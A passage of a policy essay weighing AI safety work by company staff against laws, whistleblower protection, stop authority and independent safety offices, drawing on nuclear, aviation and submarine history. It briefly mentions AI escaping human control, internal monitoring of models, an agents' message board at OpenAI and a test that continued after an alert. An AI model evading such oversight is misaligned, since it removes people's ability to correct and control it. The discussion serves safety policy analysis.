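The fines may matter less than the court orders Bonta wants. He is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change how it works. Court-ordered changes would impose a safety rule that OpenAI could not amend by itself, but they would come only after the accident.

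### Shareholders, subscribers and competitors

Other institutions push companies to go faster. On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public good against profit, but only shareholders can sue them over how they do it. Anthropic still announced its training delay 11 days after the offering. Investors do not seem to have punished the company for it, since the shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price on 4 December, according to Fortune. But the delay is only six weeks, and shareholders might react very differently to one that lost Anthropic its lead.

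Competition law can discourage caution more directly. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. American law allows a company to slow down on its own but treats an agreement between competitors to hold back their products as a serious offence. The subscribers will have to show that the companies had such an agreement and did not simply make similar statements. Even if they lose, the case may make company lawyers nervous about safety talks with competitors.

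Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for such talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A law that slowed every company would avoid this problem, because companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Amodei proposed such a law in his November essay. Its main elements, as Mowshowitz lists them, include compulsory audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project welcomed the essay but thought a national law would not be enough. Lifland explained that they expect it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small,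 far longer than the American lead over China. Without an international agreement, the United States would then face the same choice Anthropic faced when it gave up its promise to pause.

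## Should AI safety effort go to company staff or to institutions?

Rules that bind every company are probably the better way to prevent a dangerous step, because if one careful employee or company refuses to take it, a rival still can. Careful staff do more good when they make changes that can last without anyone else's agreement, such as a safer design, or when they notice problems that outsiders can't see. Some measures, such as legal protection for whistleblowers, rely on both rules and staff, though experience in other industries suggests that these measures work badly when managers resent them.

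### How far does the nuclear record carry over?

A nuclear launch happens only if somebody acts, whereas AI development continues unless somebody stops it. If everyone on the submarine B-59 had done nothing, its torpedo would not have been fired. OpenAI's cyberattack test, by contrast, continued after the alert of 27 June 2026. This difference favours institutions, because an employee who refuses to take part usually doesn't stop the project, while a rule can reverse the default, for example by requiring approval before each release.

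A refusal on B-59 would also have been enough to prevent the launch, since no rival crew was waiting to fire the same torpedo. By contrast, when Anthropic held back the first Claude, OpenAI released ChatGPT. A reader's comment on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) quotes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic. Karnofsky said that if a model might be dangerous but nobody was sure, his decision would depend on what a pause could accomplish. Governments and competitors might take the announcement of a pause seriously, or they might laugh and continue the race. This difference also favours putting safety effort into institutions, but only those that reach all the serious competitors.

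AI risk may also build up through many decisions about training methods, tests, access and alerts, without a final few minutes when one person must choose. Auditors, legislators and courts would then have time to act that the Soviet General Staff would not have had, which mostly favours institutions. Among staff, slow build-up would favour people who spend years improving a design, as the Sandia engineers did, rather than people who hope to refuse one fatal order. But institutions lose some of this advantage if development speeds up. According to the non-profit Globaia, the evaluator METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 per cent of the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

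The last difference is that AI systems do a growing share of the work, which leaves fewer people who could refuse to do it. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports, from Anthropic's share prospectus, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the company's code in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic did not define a contribution. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports a broader measure, Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based this estimate on its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work.

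These figures do not mean that Anthropic could manage without its researchers. Globaia reports that METR found that AI mostly assisted them and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. But people have fewer chances to object as agents do more between checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR finding that one of the company's models could work for at least 16 hours.

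A walkout like the one OpenAI's staff threatened in 2023 would have less force if AI agents could continue the research. Copies of one model may also all make the same mistake, unlike the officers at about 29 Soviet command centres who ignored a false alert order.

Automation therefore favours institutions over most staff, but it gives more influence to the few people who decide how the models behave. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help write the document that describes Claude's character and values. If Claude writes nearly all the code and training makes it follow that document, a good paragraph in it could affect more work than any one engineer's refusal. Carlsmith acknowledged that getting Claude to follow the document may be harder than writing it.

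Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on Cold War doctrine might have started a war in 1962 or 1983. It credits Stanislav Petrov's "basic human essence" with preventing war in 1983. That overstates his role, and somebody could have taught a machine some of his reasons. The commentary is more convincing about the danger of letting a machine decide when nobody knows how it will judge an unfamiliar case. In late 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that AI should never have the power to launch a nuclear war, an institutional rule that protects individual discretion.

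### Why careful people join AI companies

80,000 Hours' career guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in 2024) makes a qualified case for joining. Safety researchers inside a company can use stronger models and more computing power than outsiders, and people who write safety policies can talk to the staff who will have to follow them. Good practices can also spread between companies, and the guide suggests that Anthropic's safety framework influenced the ones that OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote later. It recommends roles aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risk, and advises against most others unless the applicant strongly trusts the company's leaders.

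Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, because it is unusually likely to share evidence of danger and support suitable regulation. But he does not treat this as decisive, since a person can do good inside a harmful company. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that companies like Anthropic will build something that destroys humanity's future, and thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

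Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made a more modest case in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined a rushed company that cared little about the risk of AI escaping human control but employed ten people who took it seriously. He thought they could substantially reduce the danger with perhaps 3 per cent of the company's computing power by choosing measures that needed few resources and did not get in their colleagues' way, such as monitoring how the company used its own models. A reader with experience at Google replied that hardly any useful measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed, and thought 0.3 per cent of the computing power more realistic. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill.

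The case for staff is stronger where a few people hold most of the power. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share-sale filing that a special class of share lets the founders largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jones and Olken's research on national leaders suggests that individuals matter most where constraints are weak. An adviser could therefore have a large effect while the founders trust them, but very little if that trust ends.

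### The case against joining

80,000 Hours accepts that the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies probably speed up the development of dangerous systems. Even safety work can do this. For example, researchers developed a method of training models on human ratings partly to make the models easier to control, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much of the safety research at these companies reduces risk overall.

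The Effective Altruism Forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* goes further and advises engineers never to join AI companies. It argues that most safety work there enables or excuses building more powerful models without solving the main problem. It adds that to change this, a newcomer would have to gain influence, resist the company's way of thinking, oppose its financial interests and survive the backlash. The post says this "game was already played, and the incentives won". That is too sweeping, since Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit agreement helped change it for hundreds of people. But changing the rules for departing staff is much easier than stopping a profitable model.

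People use replaceability to argue both for and against joining an AI company. 80,000 Hours is unconvinced by some applicants' argument that taking a harmful job does no harm because somebody else would take it, since companies are short of talent and the person they choose is probably better at the job than the runner-up. The same reasoning applies to a safety job, where a better researcher makes more progress. In a pivotal decision, however, what matters is whether the person would object when a replacement would not. Hiring for technical skill does not select for this willingness to object, and hiring for enthusiasm about the company may select against it.

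People who join an AI company tend to adopt their colleagues' views. 80,000 Hours warns that staff believe in their company partly because it hired people who already did, and that high pay makes leaving difficult. It advises recruits to keep friends outside the company and enough savings to quit. Carlsmith plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with him, and kept the right to publish most of his writing without his employer's approval.

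He also decided to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, partly because he could give some of the money away. A reader objected that someone who judges whether a model is safe should not lose a fortune by finding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for costly safety measures. Another reader pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them. A company could avoid much of this problem by paying its safety evaluators the same amount in cash instead of shares.

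When companies hire people to work on AI safety, they also leave fewer people who could write laws, carry out audits or understand incident reports. A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, another forum post, argued that encouraging ethically motivated people to join AI companies had weakened academics' role as independent critics and government advisers. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic already employs a worrying share of the people who work on AI safety.

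80,000 Hours discloses that Karnofsky, whose writing it recommends, co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president. These ties are a reason to read some of this debate with care.

### What a rule can reach

A law applies even to people who aren't convinced of the risk, and it stays in force when careful employees leave. It can also keep a cautious company from losing business to a reckless one. Anthropic's leaders partly accept this argument. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Mowshowitz read the share filing as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, but the company announced its six-week delay a month later.

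Incident reports can spread a lesson further than any employee could. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood a clearance to land. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 the American aviation regulator set up a confidential system for reporting such errors, and had NASA run it so that pilots would not have to confess to the agency that could punish them. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent in well over a million reports. Nobody can say how many crashes this prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons.

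Institutions are often slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to enforce rules for those models in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. If AI progress has doubled in speed, lawmakers who take five years to write a law must now anticipate what would once have been ten years of change.

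Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the agency responsible for offshore safety also collected the government's royalties from drilling. The government broke up the agency after the explosion. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the obstacle was usually that regulators lack money and skill. AI companies make this worse by hiring the experts a regulator would need.

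Small fines weaken enforcement further. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, California's maximum fine, in about eight minutes. The EU's percentage-based fines would cost it much more, if the Commission is willing to impose them.

The philosopher Huw Price (2023) gives a reason to keep working on institutions even when they perform badly. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he points out that after the Challenger disaster, everyone at least knew whose job it had been to listen to the engineers. AI had no such institutions in 2023, so he thought journals, academies and individual scientists had to share the responsibility. Some laws and regulators now exist, but no one yet has a clear duty to decide whether a training run is safe enough to start.

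### A comparison with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a donor can pay for 100 careers. The 100 people can take safety jobs at frontier AI companies or campaign for a law that requires outside approval before risky training runs and releases. Without their work, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent.

An employee's expected effect is the chance of facing a pivotal decision, times the chance of deciding differently than a replacement would, times the chance that the decision lasts. With the starting figures in the table, this is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, so 100 employees would reduce risk by about 0.1 percentage points. The law's expected effect is the extra chance of adoption, times the rate of compliance, times the reduction in risk if everyone complied. This is 0.2 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.3 percentage points, about three times the reduction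 from the 100 employees.

| Assumption | Starting figure | Figure at which the options tie |
|---|---|---|
| Staff: chance that one person faces a pivotal decision | 1 in 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| Staff: chance of deciding differently from a replacement | 10% | 30% |
| Staff: chance that the decision lasts | 10% | 30% |
| Law: extra chance of adoption because of the campaign | 20 percentage points | About 7 percentage points |
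| Law: rate of compliance | 50% | About 17% |
| Law: reduction in risk if everyone complied | 3 percentage points | 1 percentage point |

The last column changes one figure at a time. The chance that a decision lasts is the assumption most likely to reverse the ranking, because it depends so much on what the employee does. If an employee refuses to release a model, a rival may release a similar one within months, so even 10 per cent could be too high. But if an employee finds a cheap way to make models safer, rivals have no reason to undo it and may copy it. If the chance is 50 per cent, the employees reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which is more than the law does.

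The campaign's effect on adoption is almost as uncertain. Replaceability applies to campaigners too, since they make no difference if the law would have passed without them. The California governor who vetoed the 2024 safety bill signed a weaker one a year later. If the 100 campaigners raised the chance of a strong law by only 5 percentage points, they would reduce the risk by 0.075 percentage points, slightly less than the staff would.

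Multiplying one employee's effect by 100 also assumes that the hundredth employee does as much good as the first. Shlegeris thought his argument for staying inside a company did not apply to Anthropic, which already had many people who would try to put reasonable safety measures in place. Ten people at a careless company might therefore do more good than another hundred at Anthropic, if the careless company let them act.

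A small harm could cancel the hypothetical employee's benefit. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours counted about 6,000 authors at a leading machine-learning conference in 2021 and concluded that one more researcher would hardly speed up the field. But if those 6,000 people together raised the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, each raised it by an average of 1 in 100,000, which is as much as the hypothetical employee lowers it. A safety researcher probably adds less risk than average, and someone who joins to build more powerful models may add more.

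### Who can blow the whistle?

Whistleblower laws are meant to make individual dissent more likely. California's 2025 AI law forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with directors and officers every quarter.

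The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, and only reports to managers, the state attorney general or federal authorities, not to journalists. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Someone who had reported the agents' message board at OpenAI in June 2026 might have struggled to show that it threatened harm on that scale. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but much dangerous AI work is legal.

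Federal law leaves similar gaps. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its employees if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. That would cover a report that the company had lied to investors about safety, but not a report that it had taken too great a risk without lying about it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would cover AI dangers more directly, but Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

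The EU's protection is broader in some ways. Since 2 August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Workers can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, and they can go public if neither acts in time or if the danger is imminent. If they are punished for it, the employer has to prove it had another reason. But the directive only covers breaches of EU law, so here too the possible research exemption might leave some reports unprotected. And most researchers at the American companies work outside the EU, so they would find it hard to rely on these rules.

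Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that insiders help expose wrongdoing and often suffer for speaking up. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed about 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the stock market regulator did. Among the employees whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to come forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees revealed 41 per cent of the cases, compared with 14 per cent elsewhere.

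AI dangers are harder to report than fraud. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that companies may keep the most important information for senior staff, that a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and that evidence which alarms an expert may not convince the public. Legal protection helps mainly with the problem of having only one chance. An incident reporting system helps with the problem of unconvincing evidence, because an official who sees 20 similar reports does not need any one of them to be conclusive.

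### Who may stop a run or a release?

Stop authority lets an employee halt work without first persuading a manager. Halting AI training need not waste much work, because developers regularly save copies of the model and can usually resume from the latest one. The company still pays for idle computers and loses time against its rivals.

The unilateralist's curse is a reason to limit how long one person's decision lasts. Suppose 1,000 employees each have the power to stop a release, and each would independently do so by mistake one time in 1,000. Mistakes would then stop about 63 per cent of releases. If a halt lasted until everyone agreed to end it, the company would soon take that power away. It could instead let any employee stop work for a day, and let a small group with no stake in the launch date decide whether to resume.

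Factories provide some encouraging evidence. In 1984 Toyota and General Motors reopened a car plant in Fremont, California, that had been one of GM's worst, staffed mostly by its former workers. Under Toyota's system, any worker could pull a cord to call for help, and the line stopped if the problem was not fixed quickly. Within about two years the plant was making some of GM's best cars. Toyota had also changed the training and management, so the cord explains only part of the improvement.

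Everyone on Deepwater Horizon had the authority to stop work as well. On 20 April 2010 a pressure test showed that oil and gas could leak into the well, but the crew and the company's representatives on the rig explained the result away and carried on. The explosion that night killed 11 people. In a survey a few weeks earlier, only about half of the workers interviewed had felt able to report risky behaviour without fear of reprisal. But fear may not explain the decision, because the people who read the test seem to have believed their own explanation, and the right to stop work only helps if someone recognises the danger.

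For AI companies, this makes stop authority more useful against mistakes than against deliberate risks. It might have ended OpenAI's test in June 2026. It would do much less if executives understood a danger, decided a competitor left them no choice, and restarted the run.

### Dissent with power behind it

Engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, were able to warn against launching Challenger. According to Price, their managers at first agreed and formally recommended a delay, but overruled the engineers after NASA officials said they were appalled. Protecting the engineers from dismissal would not have stopped the launch, because NASA and Thiokol's managers would still have had the final say. Price thinks hospitals have a better rule, that managers should not be able to override consultants on critical care.

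The US Navy gave its safety engineers that kind of power after the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. Under its SUBSAFE programme, a technical authority separate from the managers who build and run the submarines decides which designs and repairs are acceptable. The managers can choose only among the options it accepts. A separate safety office checks the records. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification.

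Better technology must explain some of this improvement, and the Navy does not have to launch a submarine before a competitor does. But after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, killing seven more astronauts, investigators found that NASA's safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. The investigators cited SUBSAFE as a better model.

The OpenAI team that Sutskever and Leike led had a similar weakness, because it depended on the company for computing power. A safety group would be harder to sideline if it had its own budget and reported directly to the board, and if training runs needed its approval to start. A company could still abolish such a group when competition intensified, unless a law required every frontier developer to have one.
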